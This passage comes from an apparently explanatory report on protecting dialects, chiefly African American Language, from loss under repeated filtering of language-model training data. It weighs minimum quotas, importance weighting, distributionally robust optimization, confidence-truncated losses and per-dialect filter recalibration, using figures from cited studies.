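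Later work with text has not filled this gap. In the experiment by Proskurina and colleagues, the versions that generated biographies from examples produced a fixed number for each profession every round, in effect a quota by profession but not by gender. Where each round continued from the latest model, the gap between men and women still rose from 13.18 to 18.82 by the second round, although it later fell as the model's accuracy dropped. A quota for AAL as a whole could similarly fail to protect its regional varieties.

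### What multilingual corpora suggest

The multilingual corpus *FineWeb2* has separate filter rules for each language, and it also sets a separate cutoff for the language identifier's confidence in each one. Some earlier corpora used one cutoff for all languages, such as 0.7 in mC4 and 0.5 in CC-100. An identifier is often less confident about a language with a close relative, so a single cutoff can remove more of that language's text even when the identifier labels it correctly.

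The team behind *FineWeb2* tested different cutoffs by training separate models for nine languages. Arabic and Russian models did best with cutoffs above 0.8, while the Swahili model did best at around 0.3. The team then adopted a formula that came close to the best values for most of the languages:

cutoff = median − one standard deviation,

with a minimum of 0.3 and a maximum of 0.9. The median and standard deviation come from the confidence scores of text labeled as that language.

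Suppose a dialect had its own label, and its confidence scores followed a bell curve with a median of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.2. The formula would give a cutoff of 0.4 and keep about 84% of the documents. The fixed cutoff of 0.65 that the original FineWeb used for English would keep about 40%.

Separate cutoffs do not guarantee that any amount of text is kept, however, and the Swahili result suggests that such a guarantee can make a model worse. Even the low cutoff of 0.3 removed almost 65% of the documents labeled Swahili, and the model performed best without them. A minimum quota high enough to keep those documents would have lowered the model's scores on the team's tests. Those tests measured skills such as reading comprehension and general knowledge, so they do not show whether the discarded text contained valuable varieties of Swahili.

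UniMax, a sampling method that Google researchers published in 2023, is closer to a quota. It divides the training budget as evenly as it can among languages but caps the number of passes over any language's text. Any budget that smaller languages have too little text to fill goes to larger ones. With a cap of four passes, C4's 447,032 labeled AAL documents could fill at most about 0.5% of a corpus the size of C4. A developer who wanted a 1% floor would have to find more text or accept more repetition.

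### What fills an AAL quota

Languages are usually easier to tell apart than dialects. Deas and colleagues asked three native speakers of AAL, all with a background in linguistics or computational linguistics, to check 1,054 texts for identifiable features of AAL. The texts came from the two versions of C4, and the tweet-based identifier had labeled them all AAL.

| Identifier's probability that a text is AAL | C4 documents in this range | Judged texts with AAL features |
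|---|---|---|
| 0.5–0.6 | 41,930 | 44.7% |
| 0.6–0.7 | 12,913 | 36.3% |
| 0.7–0.8 | 4,319 | 36.7% |
| 0.8–0.9 | 922 | 30.9% |
| Above 0.9 | 120 | 23.0% |

The identifier found less AAL as its confidence rose, the opposite of what a good identifier would do. Many of the mislabeled pages were lists of search terms and musicians' names. The identifier learned from tweets, where such names may be a useful clue to who is writing. But a web page can mention Lil Wayne dozens of times without containing a sentence of AAL.

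Raising the identifier's cutoff would therefore make a quota worse. Above 0.8, only about 30% of the texts would contain AAL features. The comparison of 16 filters described earlier took its AAL documents from above that cutoff in RedPajama-v2. The error rate may differ there, but some of those documents were probably lists of this kind too.

The annotators also judged 51% of the C4 texts with AAL features unlikely to come from a native speaker. They thought 70% of those texts were not written by a person. The rest included forum posts and corporate social media accounts that imitated AAL, often exaggerating its features.

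These figures give a rough idea of what a 1% floor would buy. Weighting each range in the table by its number of documents gives an average of 42% with AAL features. Of that text, 49% passed the native-speaker test:

1% × 0.42 ≈ 0.42% with AAL features

0.42% × 0.49 ≈ 0.21% probably from native speakers

A developer who wanted 1% from native speakers would need a floor of almost 5%, if enough text existed. A 1% floor could still be worthwhile. C4's current AAL share of 0.07% falls to about 0.014% after the same correction for native speakers. If the added documents were no worse than the existing ones, the floor would multiply that amount by 14.

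The estimate is uncertain, partly because the judged sample was not random. The researchers favored texts with high scores and texts that had survived the block list, and weighting by score range corrects for only part of this. The five ranges also contain about 60,000 documents, while the study counted 280,604 AAL documents in C4, so most of the count seems to come from texts that scored below 0.5. The study reports no such check for those texts. The identifier could still label them AAL because it chooses the most likely of several categories.

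The native-speaker figure has another problem. The study was supposed to ask about native speakers only when an annotator had judged the text human-written, which is hard to reconcile with the finding that 70% of the rejected texts seemed not to be human-written. Such judgments can also be wrong. In an earlier study, annotators judged 21% of human-written AAL texts to be unnatural or probably not written by a person. The 0.21% is best read as an order-of-magnitude estimate.

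These checks cover only text that the identifier labeled AAL, so they do not show how much AAL it missed. The identifier may label a story with narration in standard English and dialogue in AAL as WME, in which case the quota does not cover the story and it has to pass the ordinary filter.

### Harmful text and stereotypes

A minimum quota can also bring back text that a filter removed for good reason. Deas and colleagues asked the annotators whether each human-written text with AAL features reinforced a stereotype and whether it was appropriate for a language model to produce. After C4's block list had run, the annotators judged 28.9% of these texts inappropriate and 24.5% stereotypical. Both rates were higher in the version of C4 without the block list, so the list removed some harmful text as intended.

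A developer might filter harmful documents out of the quota, but the annotators agreed little on which documents were harmful. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance, their agreement was 0.188 on appropriateness and −0.021 on stereotypes, compared with 0.747 on whether a text contained AAL features. A classifier trained on a few annotators' harm judgments would mostly reproduce their opinions, and applying it to the quota would add a second filter with its own possible biases.

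Whether speakers want models to write in their dialect at all is a separate matter that a quota cannot settle.

### Copies, lyrics and variation within the dialect

A developer who is short of dialect text will be tempted to meet a minimum quota by counting copies of the same page, which add no new dialect text. The developer can prevent this by removing duplicates before counting. *FineWeb2* removes duplicates separately for each language, grouping near-identical pages and keeping one from each group. It also records the size of each group so that the developer can later repeat selected pages. In the team's tests, repeating pages this way improved the models.

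Generating new text is another way to fill a shortage. *Synthetic Data Augmentation for Fairness under Data Imbalance* (2026) argues that generating samples from chosen parts of a dataset is more flexible than duplicating or discarding existing ones. That work concerns predictive models in general. For a dialect under repeated filtering, generated text would meet the minimum quota but lower the share of the dialect's text written by people, and it could spread the generator's mistakes.

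Song lyrics are a particular risk because many websites publish them. Deas and colleagues found that nearly 15% of the AAL documents in the version of C4 without the block list, and 12% of those in C4 itself, shared a run of eight tokens (words or pieces of words) with a collection of hip hop lyrics. The true figures may be higher because no collection contains every song. Lyrics are part of the dialect's written record, but they do not resemble how most people talk or would write to a chatbot.

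A single floor also doesn't account for variation within a dialect. In C4, an automatic tagger rarely found zero plurals, as in "two dog", or negative auxiliary inversion, as in "don't nobody know", although both are relatively common among urban and rural AAL speakers. A corpus could meet its AAL floor with almost no examples of either. The identifier can also confuse dialects. Among the documents it labeled AAL, annotators found text in Hawaiʻi Creole, which shares some spellings and grammatical features with AAL. Such text may deserve its own protection, but it doesn't help AAL speakers.

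The developer could set smaller floors within the main one, such as floors for conversation, social media and lyrics, or for different regions. Each floor needs its own labels and enough text to fill it. Transcripts of conversation are the closest to everyday speech, but the set that Deas and colleagues used to test filters had only 11,787 short passages. Even the 0.11% floor for a corpus of C4's size requires about 410,000 documents.

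### When the loss moves inside the quota

Errors in the identifier become more serious when filtering repeats. Suppose that 42% of the documents labeled AAL have AAL features, the rest are lists of names and other mistakes, and the quality filter used to fill the floor keeps real AAL at 0.8 times the rate of mislabeled text. If each new collection contains only model output with the same mixture as the previous round's filtered text, real AAL falls to 19% of the labeled text after five rounds and 7% after ten. A 1% floor would still appear to be met, but real AAL would have fallen from 0.42% to 0.07% of the training data.

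The quota prevents the filter's bias from compounding between dialect and standard text, but the bias can thus still compound among the documents that count toward the quota. Choosing those documents at random would stop this in this example, because the filter would no longer favor the mislabeled ones. New human text would limit the decline if the developer could recognize that text.

A quota therefore guarantees only the floor multiplied by the fraction of labeled text that is really in the dialect. Native speakers would have to estimate that fraction again each round. A random sample of 400 documents would estimate it to within about five percentage points, ignoring the judges' errors. With a 1% floor and a measured fraction of 42%, the true fraction could be as low as about 37%, so the developer could claim at least about 0.37% AAL.

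One response to these problems is to build a better identifier. It could learn from web pages labeled by native speakers, not just from tweets, and give less weight to names and more to grammar. The tagger that Deas and colleagues used already looks for 17 grammatical constructions, but they trusted it only for trends across large collections, not for individual documents. Newer tools are not always better for small varieties. In the *FineWeb2* tests, GlotLID, an identifier that covers 1,880 languages, led to better models than an older tool for languages with plenty of text, but slightly worse ones for languages with little.

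If an improved identifier raised the share of selected text with real AAL features from 42% to 80%, a 1% floor would make text with those features 0.8% of the training data. But at the rate the annotators found, only about 0.39% of the training data would come from native speakers, because the identifier would also accept good imitations, which have the same features. To exclude imitations, a developer would need to know where a text came from, for instance by taking it from archives and community publications whose writers are known.

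## Can reweighting protect a dialect, even without dialect labels?

Reweighting changes how much each text that survives the filter counts in training, but not which texts survive. If developers know which texts are in a dialect, they can raise its share to any target, as long as some dialect text is left. Without labels, they can instead give extra weight to texts the model predicts badly. This second method provably limits the harm to every group, but the limit is too loose to be much use for a dialect as rare as AAL is in web corpora.

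### Weighting labeled text

A language model learns by reducing its loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next word. With dialect labels, a developer can multiply the loss on each dialect text by an importance weight:

weight = target share / actual share

All other texts get a weight slightly below 1, so that the total stays the same.

When a few texts carry much of the weight, averages over the corpus become noisier, as if the corpus were smaller. The usual measure is the effective sample size, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. The table shows this measure for C4, where AAL makes up 0.07% of documents.

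| Target share for AAL | Weight on each AAL document | Effective size of the whole corpus |
|---|---|---|
| 0.11% (its share before the block list) | 1.6 | More than 99.9% |
| 1% | 14 | 89% |
| 10% | 143 | 7% |

With a target of 1%, the corpus as a whole loses little. The greater risk is to what the model learns about the dialect. A weight of 143 acts roughly like showing the model each page 143 times, so the model can lower its loss by memorizing the pages, including names and typing errors, without learning grammar that it can use elsewhere. Capping the weight at four, like the four passes in the UniMax example, would limit AAL to 0.28% of the training signal. The weights also multiply the identifier's mistakes. With a 1% target, a mislabeled list of song titles would count 14 times.

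Direct evidence on weighting small dialects is missing, and results from other fields are not encouraging. *Data augmentation for the generalizability and transportability of fairness* (Kumar and Rose, 2026) notes that giving small groups more weight, or sampling them more often, has had mixed results. The study compared both methods with synthetic data in an algorithm that predicts which heart failure patients will die in hospital. The effect of synthetic data on fairness depended on the algorithm's design and on how closely new patients resembled those in the training data. The paper also warns that synthetic data can lead a model to fit the noise in a small group. Hospital records are very different from web text, but weighting a small dialect heavily poses a similar risk because it adds no new examples.

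### Text that no weight can restore

Suppose a dialect has 1,000 documents, half with a few dialect features and half with many. A filter keeps 90% of the first group and 10% of the second, leaving 450 and 50 documents. Doubling the weight of all 500 restores the dialect's original share, but documents with many dialect features now make up a tenth of that share, down from half.

The developer could weight each kind of document by 1 divided by its survival rate. This gives the lightly marked documents a weight of 1.1 and the heavily marked ones a weight of 10, which restores the original balance. However, the effective sample size falls from 500 to 180, because half the total weight rests on 50 documents. If the filter had removed every heavily marked document, the formula would require dividing by zero. The same problem arises with C4's block list, which removes every page containing a listed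 word, and with words that appear in no surviving text.

When filtering is repeated, the weight of 1.25 that cancels an *r* of 0.8 is right only while *r* stays the same. In the simple model with 10% human text, if *r* fell to 0.7, the dialect would settle at 41% of its original share despite the weight. If *r* rose to 0.9, the weight would be too large, and the extra dialect would feed back through the model's output, bringing the dialect's share to 2.3 times its original level after ten rounds. The developer therefore has to measure the share again each round and compute the weight from a fixed target.

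### When badly served users leave

Online services rarely know which dialect their users speak. In *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018) looked for a method that works without this information in services, such as speech recognizers, that retrain on data from their own users. A model that minimizes average loss tends to serve a large group better than a small one, because the large group contributes more to the average. People in the small group get worse results and leave more often, so the next model has less of their data and serves those who remain even worse.

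For each group, the study models this as:

users in the next round = current users × retention rate + new users

A smaller share of a group's users stay as the group's loss rises, even though nobody filters any text. Wyllie and colleagues call this process disparity amplification and distinguish it from model collapse. Taori and Hashimoto's later bound does not cover departing users. A dialect could lose text through both departures and filtering if its speakers stopped writing to a chatbot that served them badly while a filter removed their text from the web crawl.

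Even a service that treats two groups equally at first may not keep doing so. In one of Hashimoto and colleagues' examples, half the users have the value −1 and half have the value +1, and the model must use one number for everybody. A user's loss is the squared distance between that number and their own. The average, 0, gives both groups a loss of 1. The fraction of users who stay is *e* to the power of minus their loss, here about 37%, and equal numbers of new users join each group.

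If chance brings the +1 group to 51%, the average moves to 0.02. The loss falls to 0.96 for that group and rises to 1.04 for the other. About 38% of the +1 users then stay, compared with 35% of the −1 users. New arrivals only partly reduce the imbalance, so the +1 group's share still rises to 51.1%. At first the imbalance grows by about a tenth each round. Eventually the model's number is close to +1, and almost none of the −1 users stay.

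Hashimoto and colleagues proved that an equal balance between groups is unstable if a small change in the mix of users affects the groups' losses more than new arrivals can offset. They also simulated a classifier that could serve two equal groups well, with 1,000 new users joining each group every round. When the classifier minimized average loss, one group's accuracy dropped quickly after about 300 rounds in most runs.

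### Minimizing the worst case

Their alternative is distributionally robust optimization (DRO). It minimizes the highest average loss across many reweightings of the data, rather than the average loss on the original data.

The allowed reweightings form a "chi-square ball". Every text starts with a weight of 1, and the average weight must stay at 1. A reweighting is inside the ball if its weights' average squared difference from 1 is at most a chosen radius.

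This covers groups that nobody has labeled. Suppose a group makes up a share *a* of the texts. One possible reweighting gives each of its texts a weight of 1/*a* and every other text a weight of zero, so the average loss under that reweighting is the group's own loss. If the ball contains this reweighting, the worst-case loss is at least as high as the group's loss, and reducing the worst case lowers the ceiling on the group's loss. Hashimoto and colleagues prove that a radius of

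(1/*a* − 1)²

is large enough to cover every group if *a* is the smallest group's share.

The guarantee holds over many rounds only if the smallest group never shrinks below *a*. Hashimoto and colleagues give a condition for this. Suppose no group keeps more than 90% of its users in a round, dialect speakers make up 0.12% of new users, and the developer wants them to stay above 0.1% of all users. They will if no more than 12% of them leave each round. If the worst-case loss is low enough to keep departures within that limit in every round, the same radius continues to cover them. The researchers acknowledge that the condition is hard to verify in practice.

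In the simulation, DRO kept accuracy at about 80% for the group that average-loss training had stopped fitting. Accuracy for a group was 75% even when it made up only 1% of the data. But the simulated groups were two tidy clusters of points, whereas web text also contains spam and garbled pages that any model predicts badly.

### What the guarantee means for a rare dialect

The radius increases rapidly as a group gets rarer, and a larger radius lets the worst case concentrate the weight on fewer texts. With a radius of *R*, all the weight can rest on as little as 1/(*R* + 1) of the corpus.

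| Smallest group's share | Radius | Smallest part of the corpus that can carry all the weight | Documents, in a corpus of C4's size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 16 | 5.9% | 21 million |
| 1% | 9,801 | 0.01% | 37,000 |
| 0.07% | About 2 million | 0.00005% | About 180 |

With AAL at 0.07%, the guarantee still holds mathematically, but its ceiling is at least as high as the average loss on the 180 documents in the corpus with the highest loss. Even with no protection, AAL's average loss would very likely be no higher than that.

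Part of the problem is that the proof uses a larger radius than it needs, because it bounds the squared difference from 1 by its maximum. Averaging that difference over the corpus shows that a radius of 1/*a* − 1 is enough, which is 4 for a group with a 20% share, 99 for 1%, and about 1,430 for 0.07%. With the smaller radius, the weight must be spread over at least as many documents as the group contains.

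Even this improvement may not help a rare dialect. Suppose standard pages have a loss of 3 and AAL pages have a loss of 4, while another 0.07% of the corpus consists of garbled pages with a loss of 9. The worst-case loss is then 9, so the guarantee ensures only that AAL's loss is at most 9.

DRO could also ignore AAL completely in this example. In practice, DRO ignores texts whose loss is below a cutoff and counts the others by the square of the excess. The best cutoff here would be at least 4, so only the garbled pages would count.

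A biased filter makes matters worse because it keeps removing dialect text even when the model predicts it well. Training with DRO may help keep dialect speakers using a service, but it does not change *r*. If AAL starts at 0.11% and the data consist only of model text filtered at *r* = 0.8, its share falls to about 0.012% after ten rounds. The radius in the original proof would have to grow from about 825,000 to 72 million to keep covering AAL.

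### The autocomplete experiment

Hashimoto and colleagues also tested DRO on AAL, using a tool that suggests the next word as someone types. They trained bigram models, which predict each word from the one before it, on 366,361 tweets. Earlier researchers had assigned the tweets to AAL or WME by estimating the writers' demographics. Hashimoto's team trained one model with average loss and one with DRO for each of five mixtures, in which AAL made up 10%, 40%, 50%, 60% or 90% of the tweets.

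The researchers recruited 1,000 participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each participant used one system to retype ten tweets, all in AAL or all in WME, with a mouse and an on-screen keyboard. Fifty people tested each combination of system and dialect. Afterward, participants rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5 and said whether they would use the suggestions for their own writing. The researchers used these answers to estimate satisfaction and retention for other mixtures, then simulated how the number of users would change over time.

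DRO raised median satisfaction in the AAL group from 3.7 to 4.0 and retention from 0.7 to 0.85. Satisfaction and retention in the WME group fell slightly. If new users arrived at a constant rate, keeping 85% of users each round instead of 70% would eventually double the number of users.

This is encouraging evidence that extra weight on hard-to-predict text can help with a dialect. But participants were assigned to AAL tweets whether or not they spoke AAL, and the rounds were only simulated. The lowest AAL share was also more than 140 times its share of C4. The AAL group was more satisfied than the WME group under DRO, which the researchers had not expected. Participants' comments suggested that they valued help with slang more than with common words, so loss did not fully measure how useful the tool was to them.

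### Noise and the wrong minority

DRO selects texts by their loss, regardless of why the loss is high. Hashimoto and colleagues describe this as an open problem. Statisticians usually guard against outliers by giving them less weight, but DRO gives them more. Noise loosens its guarantee considerably, and an adversary could create text that looks like that of a badly served minority. In a web crawl, spammers could gain influence by publishing text that models predict poorly.

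Wyllie and colleagues object that DRO may protect some worse-off group without protecting the people who have faced discrimination. They therefore consider it unsuitable for repairing historical harm, and their own method, STAR, labels groups explicitly. Hashimoto and colleagues had also warned that the groups DRO implicitly protects may differ from real demographic groups, and they advised against using it for loans, criminal justice or admissions.

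If labels are available, group-robust training avoids some of these problems. The developer calculates the average loss for each named group and gives more weight to the group with the highest average. Garbled pages outside those groups then get no extra weight, and a few bad pages within a large group have little effect on its average. But the developer again needs a dialect identifier. The group with the highest loss may also be hard to predict for reasons unrelated to dialect, such as short posts with little context, and could keep gaining weight without its loss falling. Comparing texts of similar length, topic and genre would be fairer.

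Grouping pages by website is a possible compromise when dialect labels are poor. A community forum with consistently high loss might deserve more weight, while a single strange page would not. This would help mainly where speakers of the dialect gather on the same sites.

### Weighting words by the model's confidence

More recent methods use a model's confidence to decide what should count in training. Zibakhsh Shabgahi, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2025), in *FORTIFAI*, found that a fine-tuned language model assigned higher probabilities to words in its own output than to words in text it had not seen. They proposed truncated cross-entropy, a loss function that skips words the model already predicts with high confidence. If the model gives the correct next word a probability *p*, the loss is

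−log(*p*) if *p* ≤ *γ*, and 0 if *p* > *γ*.

The threshold *γ* is typically 0.9, so a word with a probability of 0.95 has no effect on training, while one with a probability of 0.05 counts as usual. The method works on individual words (strictly, tokens) and doesn't require knowing which texts a machine wrote.

It might help a dialect for the same reason. After "he", a model trained mostly on standard English will give "is running" a higher probability than "running", so the AAL form is likely to keep its full loss. A typing error in the same position is likely to keep its full loss too. The loss function also has no effect on sentences that a filter has already removed.

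Zibakhsh Shabgahi and colleagues tested the method with two small models, LLaMA-3.2-1B and Gemma-3-1B, over six stages of training. The first stage used only human text. Before each later stage, the latest model rewrote all the existing data, and the researchers added a batch of new human text the same size as the first. The human share fell to about a sixth by the last stage. They also tested focal loss, which multiplies the usual loss by (1 − *p*)² and so gradually reduces a prediction's influence as the model's confidence rises.

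The table shows accuracy for LLaMA on Wikipedia text. BLiMP tests grammar, HellaSwag tests common-sense sentence completion, and the last row covers facts from the first batch of human text.

| Test | Ordinary loss, stage 1 | Ordinary loss, stage 6 | Truncated loss, stage 6 | Focal loss, stage 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLiMP | 75.1% | 63.3% | 63.6% | 67.5% |
| HellaSwag | 58.5% | 45.7% | 48.4% | 49.6% |
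| Facts from the first batch | 80.3% | 64.3% | 68.2% | 68.1% |

Both alternatives preserved more than ordinary loss did, but most of the decline remained. The study's headline result is that models tolerated 2.3 times as much synthetic data before accuracy on the first batch fell below 75%. Its conclusion gives 1.7 instead, which better fits LLaMA's stage-by-stage results on Wikipedia text. On a second dataset that added common-sense and math problems, LLaMA's accuracy was below 75% by the second stage with both ordinary and truncated loss.

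None of these tests included a dialect. BLiMP rewards standard English grammar, so a model could improve its BLiMP score while losing the grammar of AAL. Better scores on general tests are also weak evidence about particular groups, since Proskurina and colleagues saw the gap between men and women widen while perplexity improved.

Independent results suggest that the method mainly affects confidence. In *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026) had a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, answer 3,000 questions and then trained it on its own answers, for five rounds. On 600 separate multiple-choice questions, its accuracy fell from 57.3% to 56.7% with ordinary loss, 56.8% with truncated loss and 56.5% with focal loss. After adjusting for the model's initial overconfidence, they found that ordinary loss left it about five percentage points too confident. Truncated loss kept the error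 to about two points, while focal loss made the model 13 points too cautious. Because accuracy barely fell under any method, the experiment could not show whether truncated or focal loss prevents a severe collapse.

Developers can apply the same idea to whole documents by prioritizing those that a model predicts poorly. This would counter a quality filter's bias toward predictable standard prose, but it would also favor garbled pages. The opposite policy looks risky. In a single run, Sumit and colleagues kept only the half of a model's answers in which it was most confident, and the model became more overconfident than when they kept a random half.

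The researchers traced much of the model's growing confidence to how it generated its training answers. At each step, it chose only among the likeliest words that together had 95% of the probability. In the first round, one word alone reached that threshold at 73% of steps, so no other word could be chosen. By the end, this had risen to 90%. Under this rule, a dialect form with a 3% probability would never appear where the standard form had 96%. Training on each answer twice contributed even more to the growing confidence. When the researchers removed the restriction and trained on each answer once, the variety of the model's word choices stayed steady, although they tested this combination in only a single run. A developer can make both changes when training a model on its own output, but can't control the settings other people used to generate the text in a web crawl.

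## Does recalibrating the filter every round stop the loss?

Recalibration corrects the filter itself, whereas reweighting leaves the filter biased and compensates afterward. In each round, the developer measures the filter's retention or error rates for each dialect, then resets its cutoffs or scores so that those rates match.

Recalibrating the filter every round would stop it from reducing the dialect's share if every correction were exact, but corrections usually leave some bias. Without new human text, the remaining bias compounds as the original did, but more slowly. Even when recalibration holds the dialect's share steady, the variety within the dialect can shrink.

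### Cutoffs, scores and labels

The cutoff is the easiest part of the filter to reset. Suppose the quality scores of standard text follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and dialect scores follow a curve of the same shape with a mean of −0.5. A developer who wants the top 30% of standard text sets the cutoff at 0.52. Only 15% of dialect text scores that high, so *r* is 0.51. A separate dialect cutoff of 0.02, which is 0.5 lower, keeps 30% of both and restores *r* to 1.

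Adding 0.5 to the score of every dialect document has the same effect. It is more convenient when the developer samples pages by score instead of using a single cutoff. Both methods need a dialect label for every document, so they inherit the dialect identifier's errors. They also leave the order of documents within the dialect unchanged. If the classifier ranks a list of song titles above a well-told story in AAL, it will still do so after the correction.

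Retraining the classifier can change that order. The developer asks people who know the dialect to label examples, then builds a training set in which dialect text is equally common among the approved and rejected examples. Dialect alone then no longer helps the classifier tell the two groups apart. Only the training set needs dialect labels, not the whole crawl. Other differences between the groups can still bias the classifier. If most of the approved dialect examples are interviews, for instance, it may learn to favor interviews.

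### How exact the correction has to be

In the bell-curve example, a correction that removes four-fifths of the gap leaves dialect scores 0.1 too low and raises *r* only to 0.89. Raising *r* to 0.95 requires removing about 91% of the gap. Stricter filters require more accurate corrections. If the filter keeps only the top 10% of standard text, *r* is 0.84 with the same leftover gap of 0.1.

Without new human text, even an *r* of 0.95 does not stop the loss. In the simple model, the dialect's share would keep falling, reaching 8% of its original level after fifty rounds. With 10% human text, it would hold at 66%.

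Errors that go in both directions do less damage because they partly cancel. Suppose *r* is right on average but misses 1 by about 5% in a typical round. After fifty rounds of model text, the dialect's share has roughly a two-in-three chance of being between 70% and 140% of its starting value. That range keeps widening because each correction starts from the share the last one left. The developer could stop the drift by aiming for the original share in every round, but that would amount to a minimum quota.

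### Equal retention and equal error rates

Setting *r* to 1 makes the filter keep the same fraction of each variety. A developer might instead want the filter to wrongly remove the same fraction of good text from both varieties and wrongly keep the same fraction of bad text. These goals conflict when one variety contains a larger share of bad text than the other.

Let *u* be the unwanted fraction of a variety's text, *a* the fraction of wanted text that the filter keeps, and *b* the fraction of unwanted text that it keeps. The filter's overall retention rate for that variety is

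(1 − *u*) · *a* + *u* · *b*.

If *a* and *b* are the same for both varieties, their retention rates differ by (*a* − *b*) times the difference in *u*. If *u* differs, the rates match only when *a* equals *b*, and such a filter cannot distinguish wanted text from unwanted text.

Suppose that 20% of standard text and 40% of dialect text are unwanted, perhaps because more of the dialect pages are spam. The last column of the table assumes that scores follow a bell curve and that dialect has a lower cutoff.

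| | Standard text | Dialect, equal error rates | Dialect, equal retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wanted text kept | 90% | 90% | 99% |
| Unwanted text kept | 10% | 10% | 37% |
| All text kept | 74% | 58% | 74% |
| Unwanted fraction of what is left | 3% | 7% | 20% |

Something like this happens when filters remove text about people. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, ran seven filters on samples of Common Crawl and counted how many mentions of named people each removed. The block list used for C4 removed 4.2% of mentions of Western women and 2.3% of mentions of Western men. Across the word lists and toxicity classifiers, pornographic actor was the occupation with the most mentions removed among Western women, though it was not among their five most common occupations before filtering. If the developer considers pornography unwanted, part of the gap comes from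 a difference in unwanted content. Closing the gap completely would mean keeping more pornography or removing more harmless text about men.

With equal error rates, the dialect can lose less in each round of filtering. In the example above, *r* is 0.78 in the first round. If each later collection consists only of model text with the same mixture as the previous round's filtered text, most of the unwanted text is already gone, so *r* rises to 0.96 in the second round and to almost 1 in the third. The dialect loses only its excess of unwanted text, and its share settles at 75% of its original level.

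That result depends on the labels. If annotators mark harmless dialect text as unwanted, the filter will remove it, and an audit that uses the same labels will find equal error rates. Equal retention is easier to check because it requires only dialect labels and a count, while checking error rates also requires someone to judge which documents should have been kept. Speakers of AAL agreed little on which texts were appropriate for a model to produce, and "quality" has no agreed definition.

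### Early attempts to correct toxicity classifiers

This labeling problem appeared early in research on toxicity detectors. *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (2021) cites a 2019 finding by Sap and colleagues that detectors associated markers of AAL with toxicity and that this led to more suppression of posts by Black authors. Debiasing methods were meant to weaken that association.

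*Mitigating Racial Biases in Toxic Language Detection with an Equity-Based Ensemble Framework* (2021) reports that models still reproduced racial biases from four widely used datasets, despite the methods already proposed to remove them. It also criticizes the usual measure of success, the false-positive rate (the fraction of harmless texts flagged as toxic), because annotators had labeled most of the AAL examples in these datasets as toxic, leaving few harmless ones to test.

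The measured false-positive rate can be misleading when the labels are wrong. Suppose annotators label 900 of 1,000 AAL posts as toxic, but 300 of those 900 are harmless. A detector that flags all 900, plus 10 of the other 100, has a measured false-positive rate of 10%. But it has flagged 310 of the 400 harmless posts, or 78%. Adjusting the detector until the measured rate was 10% for both AAL and WME would leave nearly all of those false positives in place.

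The study's solution combines a general toxicity classifier with one specialized for AAL. In its tests, this reduced the effect of the annotators' bias without lowering classification performance. A specialized classifier can learn to rank dialect texts differently, which a separate cutoff cannot do, but it still needs trustworthy labels.

### A test on 50 English dialects

*DIA-HARM* (Lucas, Murtagh and colleagues, 2026) tests false-news detectors much more broadly. It uses grammatical rules to rewrite true and false items from standard English into 50 dialects, producing about 195,000 texts. One rule changes "will join forces" to "finna join forces". Because the content stays the same, any change in a detector's output should come from the wording.

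Of the ten detectors, some were trained only on standard English, some only on dialect text and some on both. The table gives results on dialect text for five of them. The F1 score combines how often a detector is right when it flags an item with the share it finds of the items it should flag, and 100 is perfect.

| Detector | Trained on standard English | Trained on dialects | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
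| RoBERTa-Large | 87.3 | 97.1 | 96.9 |
| BERT-Large | 97.2 | 96.9 | 95.8 |
| mDeBERTa | 97.0 | 97.0 | 96.8 |
| XLM-RoBERTa | 83.3 | 85.4 | 79.7 |
| dEFEND, an older neural network | 94.8 | 88.6 | 87.5 |

Training on dialects greatly improved RoBERTa, made little difference to the two detectors that already did well, and made dEFEND worse. The main kind of error also changed, which F1 does not show. Detectors trained only on standard English tended to miss false items written by people in dialect, and this was the main error for 33 of the 50 dialects. A data filter with that bias would keep too much dialect text. After training on dialects, the main error for 43 dialects was flagging true items as false. After training on both standard English and dialects, this was the main error for all 50.

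Averaged over the detectors, the false-positive rate was 4.7 percentage points above the standard-English baseline after training on dialect, and 11.3 points above it after training on both. dEFEND, whose rate rose by 43.5 points, raised the second average a lot. If the baseline were 5%, an increase of 4.7 points would mean the filter kept true dialect items at 0.95 times the rate of true standard ones. An increase of 11.3 points would lower that ratio to 0.88, which would leave 28% of the original dialect share after ten rounds of model text.

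Lucas and colleagues also examined 31,189 errors caused by the dialect rewriting. False alarms outnumbered missed items by more than six to one, and in 81.4% of the false alarms the detector's confidence was above 0.95. Lucas and colleagues conclude that recalibrating the scores cannot solve the problem and that the detectors need different training or a different design. The figures show that a small change to an ordinary cutoff would not help much. A separate cutoff for each dialect could still work if detectors gave truly false items even higher scores, but high confidence alone doesn't show whether they do.

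*DIA-HARM* also offers discouraging evidence about correcting a language model that rates pages through its prompt. With no examples in its prompt, one small model, Llama-3.2-3B, scored 63.0 points lower on dialect text than on standard text. Worked examples in standard English reduced the gap to 18.8 points, but the same examples rewritten in dialect reduced it only to 57.3.

The study provides limited evidence about data filters. Its texts were produced by rules rather than by people who speak the dialects, and deciding whether a claim is false is a different task from judging quality. The researchers also did not repeat the process over several rounds. However, they warn that retraining on mostly standard English may bring the bias back, and they recommend monitoring each dialect over time.

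### Correcting a whole pipeline

Most pipelines use several filters, which may be biased against different groups. In Stranisci and Hardmeier's experiment, all five word lists and toxicity classifiers removed mentions of Western women at a higher rate than mentions of Western men, while the two quality classifiers removed mentions of Western men at a higher rate. The quality classifier that used Reddit-linked pages as its examples of good text removed 44.6% of the mentions of Western men and 33.1% of those of Western women.

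Relative retention (*r*), calculated for women instead of dialect, is 0.98 for C4's block list and 1.21 for that quality classifier. A developer who corrected only the block list would make the imbalance in the final corpus slightly larger. The study did not measure dialect, but a developer also needs to measure *r* for dialect across the whole pipeline as well as at each step.

Filters with the same purpose also disagree about individual texts. One toxicity classifier flagged only 35.8% of the sentences that Dolma's toxicity classifier flagged. Replacing one with the other therefore changes which texts are removed, and a dialect correction fitted to the old classifier may not work for the new one.

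Outsiders can rarely check whether developers make such corrections. Stranisci and Hardmeier reviewed 55 technical reports on language models and found that recent ones usually describe their filters only in general terms. One exception was the report on Dolma, whose developers had tested their toxicity classifier on several English dialects.

### When the reference moves

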